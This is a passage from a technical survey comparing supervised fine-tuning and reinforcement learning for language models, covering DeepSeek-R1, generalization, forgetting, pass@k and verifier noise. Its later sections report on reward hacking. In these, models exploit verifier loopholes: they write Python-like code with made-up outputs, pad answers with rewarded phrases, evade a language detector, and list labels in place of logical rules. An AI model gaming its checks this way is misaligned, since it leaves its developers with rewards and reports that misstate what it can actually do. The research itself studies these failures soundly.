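| Average score | Hard tasks (200) | Shifted tasks (241) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO alone | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT | 0.828 | 0.855 |
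| SFT, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

The shifted tasks use wordings and variants of the faults that never appear in training, but the shift is mild because they come from the same generator as the training tasks.

On a 100-point scale, SFT raised the score on the hard tasks by 52 points. Sagtani and Garg pooled the tasks that involve calculations or interacting faults for their main test. On these, GRPO after SFT added 0.22 points on the hard tasks (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on the shifted tasks (0.02 to 0.68). The gain on the shifted tasks is probably real but tiny. If they had compared only the final model with the base model, they would have found a gain of about 52 points without learning that almost all of it came from SFT.

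### Systematic and random errors

After SFT, the model was still 17.2 points short of a perfect score on the hard tasks, and GRPO closed only about 1% of that gap. Sagtani and Garg suggest that the remaining errors were mostly systematic, meaning that the model made the same mistake in every attempt.

Suppose one policy always computes 17 × 6 as 112 and another makes that mistake half the time. The first policy carries the error through to a final answer of 108 on every attempt, so every reward is 0 and GRPO provides no learning signal. The second policy's groups nearly always contain both right and wrong attempts, so their rewards differ and GRPO can use them. Partial credit doesn't help when every attempt earns the same amount. If all eight answers to a fault-diagnosis task get the same two of three parts right, each scores 0.67, which equals the group mean, so there is still no signal.

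Sagtani and Garg looked for systematic errors by comparing the SFT model's three answers to each test task. Among tasks where the average score was not perfect, all three answers got the same score on 95 of 160 hard tasks and 89 of 163 shifted tasks.

Three answers are too few to tell an error the model always makes from one it usually makes. If the model gets the missing part right 10% of the time, only 27% of groups of three answers will contain both outcomes, compared with 57% of groups of eight. GRPO also did little for the base model, which had far more room to improve. It closed about 2% of the gap to a perfect score on the hard tasks and 5% on the shifted ones. The base model may have made systematic errors too, but the simpler explanation is that 60 steps at a low learning rate were not enough to change either model much.

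Sagtani and Garg limit their claim to one small model, one random seed and one short schedule. The perfect demonstrations also favored SFT, because they gave the model the right fault codes and the required format directly, while RL would have had to find them by trial and error. Sagtani and Garg predict that RL will add more when the remaining errors are random, but have not yet tested this.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

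RL without demonstrations worked much better for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base with two equally weighted rewards, one from a verifier for mathematics, code and logic and one for marking where the reasoning ended and the answer began. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although the RL stage included no examples of either.

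R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million attempts (10,400 steps of 512), compared with 7,680 in each gpu-train-debug run. Its base model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, compared with 3 billion parameters for the gpu-train-debug model. R1-Zero's base model could also solve some competition problems before this training. At a pass rate of 15.6%, 93% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success.

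The base model had also been trained on demonstrations of a kind before RL began. DeepSeek reports that it did not deliberately add synthetic data to pretraining, but that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the pretraining data included a significant volume of reasoning traces. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says that if the correct answer is among the base model's 15 most probable guesses, RL can promote it to the most probable one.

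R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese in one answer. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with SFT on a few thousand demonstrations of readable, conversational reasoning, and then alternated between RL and SFT:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Instruction following (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: RL only | 77.9% | 75.8% | 46.6% |
| Dev1: SFT on a few thousand demonstrations | 59.0% | 66.1% | 71.7% |
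| Dev2: RL on reasoning tasks | 74.0% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| Dev3: SFT on filtered attempts and general data | 78.1% | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| R1: RL on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% |

Fine-tuning on a few thousand demonstrations raised AIME accuracy from 15.6% to 59.0%, and the RL stage that followed added 15 points. SFT provided most of the gain, as in gpu-train-debug, but here RL also added a lot. The final model, R1, reasoned about as well as R1-Zero, which was trained with RL alone. R1 scored only two points higher on AIME and four points lower on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Its main improvement over R1-Zero was in following instructions. DeepSeek argues that human solutions can even limit a model's reasoning, because they often leave out the steps where the writer reflects on and checks the work.

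A weaker base model may need SFT before RL can work. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) applied RL directly to Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on an arithmetic card game, and every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling responses from which the verifier could not extract an answer. RL also could not repair a checkpoint that had overfitted to the training rule after too much SFT. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* cites similar evidence that SFT helps later RL mainly when the base model is weak, and can do harm when it is strong. It also reports that some methods for mixing the two stages had seemed better than running SFT and then RL only because of bugs in the training software, and that SFT followed by RL did best once the bugs were fixed.

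### Does RL generalize where SFT memorizes?

The title of Chu and colleagues' paper became a common summary of how the two methods differ. In their card game, the model has to combine four cards into an expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt states the new rule. In a second task, the model navigates city streets using compass directions, such as "north", in training and relative ones, such as "left", in the test.

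Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some SFT. Chu and colleagues then gave it either more SFT or RL, with equal compute:

| Accuracy under the changed rule | Starting model | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation steps, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
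| Navigation steps, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

In the navigation tasks, most of the gap comes from SFT's collapse. The gain from RL on the card game was only about three points, and it depended on more than a scalar reward. After a wrong answer, the model got a message from the verifier and could try again. RL improved accuracy under the changed rule by 5.99 points with ten tries, but by only 0.48 with one.

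In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the collapse with the card game and with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They suspected that the fixed prompt caused it. If every training prompt gives the same values for the face cards, that part of the prompt never helps predict the answer, and the model can learn to ignore it.

Lin and colleagues tested this by deliberately mismatching the prompt and the grader. The prompt told the model to move with the numbers 1 to 4, but the grader accepted only the original words "up", "down", "left" and "right". The SFT model did nearly as well as on its training tasks, which showed that it could still solve the puzzle but was ignoring the new instruction. When they gave the moves different random names in each training example, the model learned to follow the prompt. It did much better with unseen names, and its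 success with the mismatched grader collapsed because it now answered with the numbers.

The fixed prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because Chu and colleagues' RL runs also trained on a single rule. A likely explanation is that the starting model could already follow instructions, and RL preserved this ability while SFT weakened it. RL reinforced attempts that the model had written while still using the rule in the prompt, whereas SFT trained it to imitate outside text. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that most answers still followed the changed instruction early in SFT, but the share fell quickly as training continued. Keeping the model close to its starting point also helped, though less than varying the prompts.

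If so, much of the failure was forgetting. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) criticizes many comparisons of SFT and RL for measuring whether a model keeps old abilities rather than whether it gains new ones. It also points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long reasoning traces.

Reasoning traces matter most when the test problems are harder than the training problems. Lin and colleagues trained models on 6 × 6 Sokoban grids with one box, then tested them on larger grids and on puzzles with two boxes. SFT on the correct moves alone did badly on these tests, while SFT on worked reasoning did markedly better. When they also varied the prompts, SFT on worked reasoning matched or beat their RL baselines. But the reasoning came from correct attempts by Qwen3-8B models that they had first trained on the same tasks with RL, so SFT was passing on a method that RL had already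 developed.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested transfer to less similar tasks by training on mathematics and testing on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per question produced a lower average, whether the answers came from the larger Qwen3-14B or from the RL-trained model itself. But RL used eight attempts per question, so SFT had much less data.

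When Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many correct answers as RL had found, about 39,000, it performed nearly as well as RL. Adding about 98,000 incorrect answers, to match RL's total number of attempts, made it perform equally well. Hou and colleagues suggest that the incorrect answers helped because they still contain many correct steps. SFT on the best mixture of answers, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, outperformed RL. They attribute the benefit of more data to better coverage of rare solution methods. When a language model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, larger datasets included more of the uncommon ones.

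Some of this transfer probably has little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2, about what guessing would give. The RL model scored 45.7, and the model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1. A score that far below chance suggests the model often failed to give its answer in a form the grader could read. MMLU-Pro and two other tests account for about 80% of RL's average gain across the twelve tests. RL may therefore have taught the model to finish its answers properly as much as to reason.

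Results in other studies also vary with the task. In *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), a study of legal translation, RL consistently beat SFT. It also cites an experiment with medical multiple-choice questions in which RL's accuracy on unfamiliar data was 8 points higher than SFT's. For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the gap between the two methods to the training data and tries to close it by filtering the SFT examples.

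SFT on narrow data with fixed prompts generalizes badly, and RL on the same prompts does less damage. SFT can do more than memorize, and in some experiments it caught up with RL. But RL-trained models wrote most or all of the best training text in those experiments, so the results don't show that a developer could have skipped RL.

### Does RL forget less?

A model that learns a new task can lose skills it already had, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They ran SFT and GRPO with dozens of settings each, and compared how much old performance each method lost for a given gain on the new task. GRPO hardly changed old performance, while SFT lowered it substantially for the same gain. In mathematics, even small gains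 from SFT came with a sharp loss. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective explicitly kept the model close to its starting point.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far each method moves the policy. Suppose the base model gives four answers to the arithmetic prompt, two of them correct:

| Answer | Base model | Correct answers, original ratio | Only B |
|---|---|---|---|
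| A (correct) | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| B (correct) | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| C (wrong) | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| D (wrong) | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| KL divergence from the base model | 0 | 0.69 | 2.3 |

The last two columns both describe perfect policies, but the first is as close to the base model as a perfect policy can be, and the second is much farther away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradients with a 0/1 reward converge to this closest policy. The reward doesn't distinguish A from B, so it provides no reason to change their ratio. SFT converges to whatever the examples contain, which might be only B.

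They tested the explanation on a small network that classifies handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counts as a correct label for an even image, so many different policies are perfect. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing and plotted it against the KL divergence between the base and trained models on the new task. Both methods followed the same curve, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while changes in the weights explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

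The small network also let Shenfeld and colleagues work out which set of correct labels was closest to the starting model. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on text from an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. The algorithm therefore seems to matter less than the distribution it trains the model to produce.

Another experiment tested whether RL preserves old skills because it trains on fresh text or because it learns from failures. On the science questions, training only on correct fresh attempts preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, which also learns from failures. An offline method that lowers the probability of wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT. This suggests that the fresh text protects old skills, at least on this one task.

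*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found the same gap between RL and SFT across datasets, model families and sizes. Even SFT on a model's own answers reduced performance on old tasks more than RL did for a similar gain on the new task. A lower learning rate reduced this forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) attributes more of the forgetting to how researchers choose the learning rate. Many settings come within three points of the best score on the new task, but some of them cause only mild forgetting while others lower old-task scores by more than 12 points. A researcher who looks only at the new task can easily pick a destructive one. This is a good objection to comparisons that tune SFT for a single score. It applies less to *RL's Razor*, which compared the best available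 balance between learning and forgetting for each method.

The effects of SFT also depend on how similar the model is to the one that wrote its training text. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned a Gemma model and a Qwen model on solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The Gemma model forgot much more, and the fine-tuned Qwen model beat the RL models on GPQA Diamond. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cites other work in which SFT caused less forgetting when the training text was close to what the current policy would write.

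The KL explanation is less certain than the finding that RL forgets less. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the RL model preserved old skills better than the SFT model, even though its outputs had moved further from the base model, as measured by KL. The paper proposes that SFT reorganizes the internal components that perform the old tasks, while RL mostly reuses them. With little training, the two methods preserved old skills about equally well, and SFT damaged them only as it learned more of the new task. If the KL result holds for other models, something other than a small KL on the new task must sometimes protect old skills.

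Forgetting may also be one reason developers run SFT before RL. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) notes that SFT after RL substantially degrades the model. It finds that SFT changes the weights much more than RL does at every layer, and suggests that these changes overwrite what RL taught. The weaker correlation between weight changes and forgetting in *RL's Razor* is evidence that this isn't the full explanation.

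### Does RL only sharpen what the base model can do?

A model's average accuracy can rise because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it now solves more reliably the problems it could already solve sometimes. *Pass@k* helps to separate the two. It is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem with pass rate $p$, the chance of this is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

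Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2%. After RL, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Average accuracy, or pass@1, rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the RL model solves only one, so pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models did better when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each model had 128 attempts per problem. In one of their own RL runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%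 while pass@256 steadily fell.

With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck despite faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

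Several changes to training and sampling did not reverse the result. Raising the number of attempts per prompt from 8 to 32 helped only slightly. A KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy near the base model, left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably. Raising the RL model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's did not close the gap, so lost variety is only part of the cause. Six RL algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, gave similar results. With each algorithm, the RL model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

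SFT on a stronger model's solutions expanded what a model could solve. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which had clearly higher pass@$k$ at every $k$. The comparison with RL favors SFT, because the solutions came from a far larger model, while the RL version had only its own attempts to learn from. The result still fits the idea that a demonstration, unlike a score, can contain a method that the model would almost never find.

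Later papers dispute the general claim. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) trained for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and reports that its RL model solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can go beyond the base model when a curriculum controls the order in which the model sees problems. Yue and colleagues themselves describe their result as a limit of current methods, and suggest that more training, better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might overcome it.

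The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so any base model would solve any problem with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose values of $k$ that someone could realistically run. But with at most 256 attempts, they can't distinguish a solution that the base model would find once in a million attempts from one it effectively can't find.

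That matters most for long tasks. If a problem has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, and its pass@256 is 0.02%. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. RL has only sharpened abilities the base model already had, but the model can now solve a problem that it could not solve in practice before. It would have to learn the steps on shorter problems first, which a curriculum can provide, because a policy that succeeds once in a million attempts gets almost no reward to learn from.

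A high pass@256 helps a user only if they can run 256 attempts and pick out a correct one. If they have a verifier to do this, the base model's wider coverage may be more useful than the RL model's reliability. Without a verifier, the user has to rely on a single answer, which is much more likely to be right after RL.

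## Why reinforcement learning suits verifiers, and what verifier errors do

Most of the successful RL runs described so far got their rewards from a verifier. The argument for this pairing has four premises. RL produces new answers during training, so it needs a function that can score any answer, whereas the supervision for SFT comes with the data. Training calls that function so often that each call has to take little time and compute. Checking an answer has to be easier than producing one, because otherwise the developer could write the answers and use SFT. And the function has to stay accurate as the policy's answers change, because training reinforces whatever earns reward, including wrong answers that the function marks as correct.

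### Scoring answers nobody has written

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{200}$ possible texts of 40 tokens. SFT on "What is 17 × 6 − 4?" needs only one of them, a worked solution. On-policy RL might have to score any of them, and there are too many to store a score for each. The rule "the last number equals 98" can score them all, and a person has to supply only the number 98.

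Only on-policy training needs a function that can score any text, since reward-weighted regression and other methods that use stored scores work without one. This requirement doesn't favor verifiers over judges, because a judge can also score any text, and so can a person who reads and marks each attempt.

### The cost of a call

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) taught small models to add and subtract decimals. Each run had 500 steps of 256 attempts, so the verifier was called 128,000 times. A person checking one attempt per minute would need about 2,100 hours, roughly a working year. Checking the 5.3 million attempts that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero would take that person more than 40 working years.

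This rules out human marking of every attempt, but not the use of models. Gupta and Joshi describe two systems in which a model rechecks the answers that a rule has rejected. One added 2.3 points of accuracy and increased training time by 25.7%. The other, which used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per step by 6%. Generating the attempts also takes a lot of compute, so rechecking them with a small model may add little to the total.

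### Checking against producing

Checking that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051 takes one multiplication, but finding them takes a search. Swamy and colleagues argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this kind of *generation-verification gap* explains why RL often beats training directly on the same data. They first show why RL's advantage is puzzling.

The data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, labeled to show which answer people preferred. An offline method raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. The standard example is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). An online method first fits a reward model to the pairs, then trains the policy on its own attempts, using the reward model's scores. All of the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the pairs. Sampling from the policy adds none, so using a reward model can lose some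 of that information but cannot add to it.

Both methods usually assume that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and people prefer A 80% of the time. The best reward model then scores A higher than B by log 4, or about 1.39. RL with a bonus for varied output produces a policy whose probabilities are proportional to $e^{r}$, so it chooses A four times as often as B, or 80% of the time. The offline method skips the reward model and uses the policy's log-probabilities as the scores. These must also differ by log 4, so the policy again chooses A 80% of the time.

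Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same solutions in general if optimization is exact and the policies and reward models can represent the same functions. With a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the proof also requires that the network can represent the ideal policies.

The two methods gave different results in practice. The researchers trained small open models from the Pythia family to summarize posts, and GPT-4o compared the summaries with human ones. They used the DPO loss and the same settings throughout to isolate the effect of fresh text. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model chose the best and worst as a new pair.

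| Share of comparisons won against human summaries | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

A second pass of offline DPO brought the smaller model only to 52.2%, so extra training steps don't explain the gap. The researchers also report evidence against five other explanations, including the claims that fresh samples are valuable in themselves and that reward models can learn from more data than policies can.

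They favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the same pairs train a reward model more reliably than they train a policy. RL then has to consider only the policies that are best according to some simple reward function, a much smaller set than all policies. One piece of evidence is that, when reward models chose among up to 25 summaries from a policy with 6.9 billion parameters, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters chose nearly as well as one with 6.9 billion.

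If this explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. In the first, each summary was only two words long, so there was little to plan. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons and online DPO won 23.2%. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a hidden human summary. To predict this score exactly, a reward model would have to know the hidden text, and a model that knew that text could write it out. The score was 0.354 after offline DPO, 0.352 after online training, and 0.358 after another pass of offline DPO.

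Both results fit the explanation, but two-word summaries differ from ordinary ones in many other ways. The scores in these experiments also came from a learned reward model, which is a judge in the sense used here. A programmatic verifier is a more extreme case, because the developer writes the function and the model doesn't have to learn it from data.

Like ROUGE-L, the arithmetic checker relies on a known answer, here "98", but SFT on that number alone doesn't teach a model how to solve the next problem. RL has an advantage here because checking the number is easier than writing the reasoning that leads to it. In Sagtani and Garg's fault-diagnosis tasks, a program generated the complete answers, so demonstrations were as easy to produce as scores and RL lacked this advantage.

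### Random errors

Even an imperfect verifier can point training in the right direction if its errors are random. Let $a$ be the false-positive rate, the chance that the verifier passes a wrong attempt, and $b$ the false-negative rate, the chance that it fails a correct one. Suppose neither rate depends on the form of the answer. A policy with a true pass rate of $p$ then has an expected reward of

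$$(1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1 - a - b)\,p$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, this is $0.1 + 0.7p$. A policy that is right 25% of the time gets an average reward of 0.275, compared with 0.45 for one that is right 50% of the time and 0.73 for one that is right 90% of the time. These differences are 30% smaller than with a perfect verifier, but the more accurate policy still gets a higher average reward. This holds whenever $a + b$ is below 1. If the sum is exactly 1, every policy gets the same average reward, and if it is above 1, wrong answers get more reward on average than correct ones.

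GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes $a$, and divides by the standard deviation, which rescales the signal again. At a pass rate of 25% and with large groups, a perfect verifier gives correct attempts an advantage 2.31 higher than wrong ones get. With the noisy verifier, the average difference is 0.7 / 0.447 = 1.57, so the push toward correct answers is about two thirds as strong.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out what this implies for a whole training run, using a simplified model without clipping or a KL penalty. If $a + b$ is below 1, the policy eventually becomes perfect, and noise affects only how long that takes. False negatives particularly slow the last part of training. Doubling the number of steps eventually cuts the error rate to a quarter without them, but only to half with them. When nearly all attempts are correct, most of the attempts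 the verifier rejects are correct too.

The same researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with artificial noise. As predicted, accuracy rose when $a + b$ was below 1 and fell when it was above 1. But real runs end before the policy becomes perfect, so noise below that threshold can still lower the final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that when $a + b$ was 0.7, the model reached 16.0 if most errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise. Longer training might not close such a gap if the run has a KL penalty, because noise weakens the reward but not the penalty, so the policy settles closer to the reference model.

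### How much noise training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. In their main experiment, they reversed every test result in a randomly chosen share of the groups of attempts. With no results reversed, the model's average reward late in training, measured with the correct test results, was 0.890. It stayed within one point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, was two points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40%. These figures are uncertain because the study used only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting. With 20% of groups reversed, the 95% interval extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

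Reversing every result in a group is a mild kind of noise because it only changes the sign of each advantage. With 30% of groups reversed, the average update before clipping is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the clean one, so it still points in the same direction. Reversing 10% of individual results lowered the best reward from 0.900 without noise to 0.864, while reversing 10% of groups lowered it only to 0.891.

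Prompts that the policy never solves may explain part of the difference. If all eight attempts in a group fail every test, reversing every score leaves the scores equal, so GRPO makes no update. If each score instead has an independent 10% chance of being reversed, 57% of these groups contain at least one false pass, and in nearly all of those GRPO makes an update based only on noise. These updates cancel out on average, but they make training more erratic.

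The noise was also mild because Plesner and colleagues drew it afresh each time a prompt came up, whereas an error in an answer key recurs on every pass. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested such recurring errors in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* by replacing some reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most models did nearly as well as with a clean set. Qwen models trained on mathematics or science still improved with 70% replaced. Llama models on the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph problems, did worse once 50% or more were replaced.

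A model can learn even when 70% of its answer key is wrong, because the verifier passes a wrong attempt only if it matches the wrong key. If the most common mistake accounts for 30% of wrong attempts, then $a$ is about 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and $b$ is about 0.7, so their sum is 0.91, still below 1. This is only a rough guide, because the errors now depend on the prompt and the answer. On each problem with a wrong key, the reward favors the wrong answer.

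That also suggests why Llama did worse. A model that memorizes the answer to each problem will learn wrong keys as readily as right ones, whereas only right keys consistently support improving a method used across many problems. Llama's reward during mathematics training was nearly the same no matter how many keys were wrong, which looks like memorization. Its reasoning also supported its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did, as judged by a language model.

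Further training before RL made Llama more tolerant of wrong answer keys. Rahman and colleagues pretrained a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on 52 billion more tokens of mathematics and applied SFT on worked solutions that included the reasoning. RL with 70% wrong keys then improved the model's test results. The gains were only modest when SFT used the same problems without the reasoning, and there were none when SFT included the reasoning but the model had no extra pretraining. How much verifier error RL can tolerate therefore depends partly on the policy being trained.

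Other results show the same dependence on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that reversed the rewards on a random 40% of questions, after which Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although $a + b$ was only 0.6. They also cite evidence that when one group of researchers built a wrong answer key from a model's mistakes, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. An experiment that doesn't check for this will overstate how much noise training can tolerate.

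### Gains from random rewards

A coin-flip reward has $a = b = 0.5$, so on average it should teach nothing. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's release.

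One explanation is GRPO's clipping. With random rewards, increases and decreases in a token's probability cancel out on average, unless clipping stops one more often than the other. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 and the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2 times that value. The upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops an increase, but it can stop further decreases below 0.72. Random rewards can therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, that included reasoning in the style of computer code, which may have helped it solve mathematics problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change how varied the outputs are, and that the model gains no information from the reward.

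A second explanation, from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is that the results are unreliable because the model had seen the test problems in training. Gupta and Joshi report a test in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On a benchmark without contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation with an analysis of the network's layers and argues that training activates memorized answers.

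Neither explanation is settled. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain from random rewards. If so, the gains may depend more on how strong the model is to begin with.

Whatever the cause, a large gain by a Qwen2.5-Math model on an older benchmark is weak evidence that the reward taught it anything. Part of the large gains that Xiong and colleagues reported for such a model might have appeared even with random rewards. Their comparisons between methods are more reliable because every method started from the same model, but one method could still be better only at bringing out memorized answers. The problem is widespread, since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

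The best protection is to include a run with random rewards and to test on new problems. Chaudhry did both, and random rewards lowered accuracy on his synthetic task. Egashira and colleagues also used newly generated arithmetic problems, which makes contamination unlikely.

### Errors the policy can trigger

The formula for random errors becomes unreliable when a policy can influence the verifier's mistakes. Suppose the arithmetic checker passes every attempt that contains the word "python", as well as those that end in 98. If 5% of wrong attempts contain the word, $a$ is 0.05 and $b$ is zero. These error rates are low, but an attempt with the word always passes, while the others pass only 25% of the time. Training therefore tends to make the word more common, which raises the false-positive rate.

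Egashira and colleagues tested rules of this kind on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct verifier, the OLMo model reached about 86% accuracy. Random verifier errors only delayed learning. Accepting any answer containing "Certainly" left accuracy at about 64%, and accepting any containing "python" reduced it to 0.6%.

The two words had different effects because they came with different behavior. The model added "Certainly" at the start and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Once nearly every attempt contained the word, they all got the same reward, and learning stopped. With "python", the model wrote Python-like code that was never run and made up the output. Training reinforced this instead of the arithmetic.

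To predict the outcome for other phrases, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average advantage a correct verifier would have given to attempts containing each phrase. Common phrases with a negative average led to collapse, and common ones with a positive average led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative average mostly disappeared before training could reinforce them.

The verifier's overall error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In one experiment, the verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one, and the model's accuracy stopped rising early. The researchers then narrowed this range to the half on one side of the correct answer. The new verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but training with it produced a worse policy, apparently because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

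False negatives that depend on the form of an answer did less damage. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. The OLMo model found repetitive wording that got past the language detector. Both models learned more slowly and picked up an odd habit, but they still had to answer correctly to earn a reward.

In the cases where accuracy had stopped rising, using a correct verifier on every tenth step was mostly enough to restore learning. Preventing a collapse took a correct verifier on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. A developer can therefore use a resource-intensive check on only some of the steps, but may need it often if the check used on the other steps rewards something harmful.

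Some false positives in real verifiers never become loopholes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied three families of models trained on programming tests with natural gaps. Close to half of the reward that got through these gaps went to programs with real bugs. But the share of such rewards did not grow in any family, and performance on held-out problems stayed within a margin the researchers had set in advance. This is likely because a bug that slips past one problem's tests usually doesn't help with the next problem, whereas "python" worked on every problem.

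### Lists in place of rules

The loopholes in the arithmetic experiments were artificial, but *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied one that arises naturally in logic puzzles. A model receives descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the trains and checks that each gets the right label. But a model can also pass by listing the answers: train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound, and so on.

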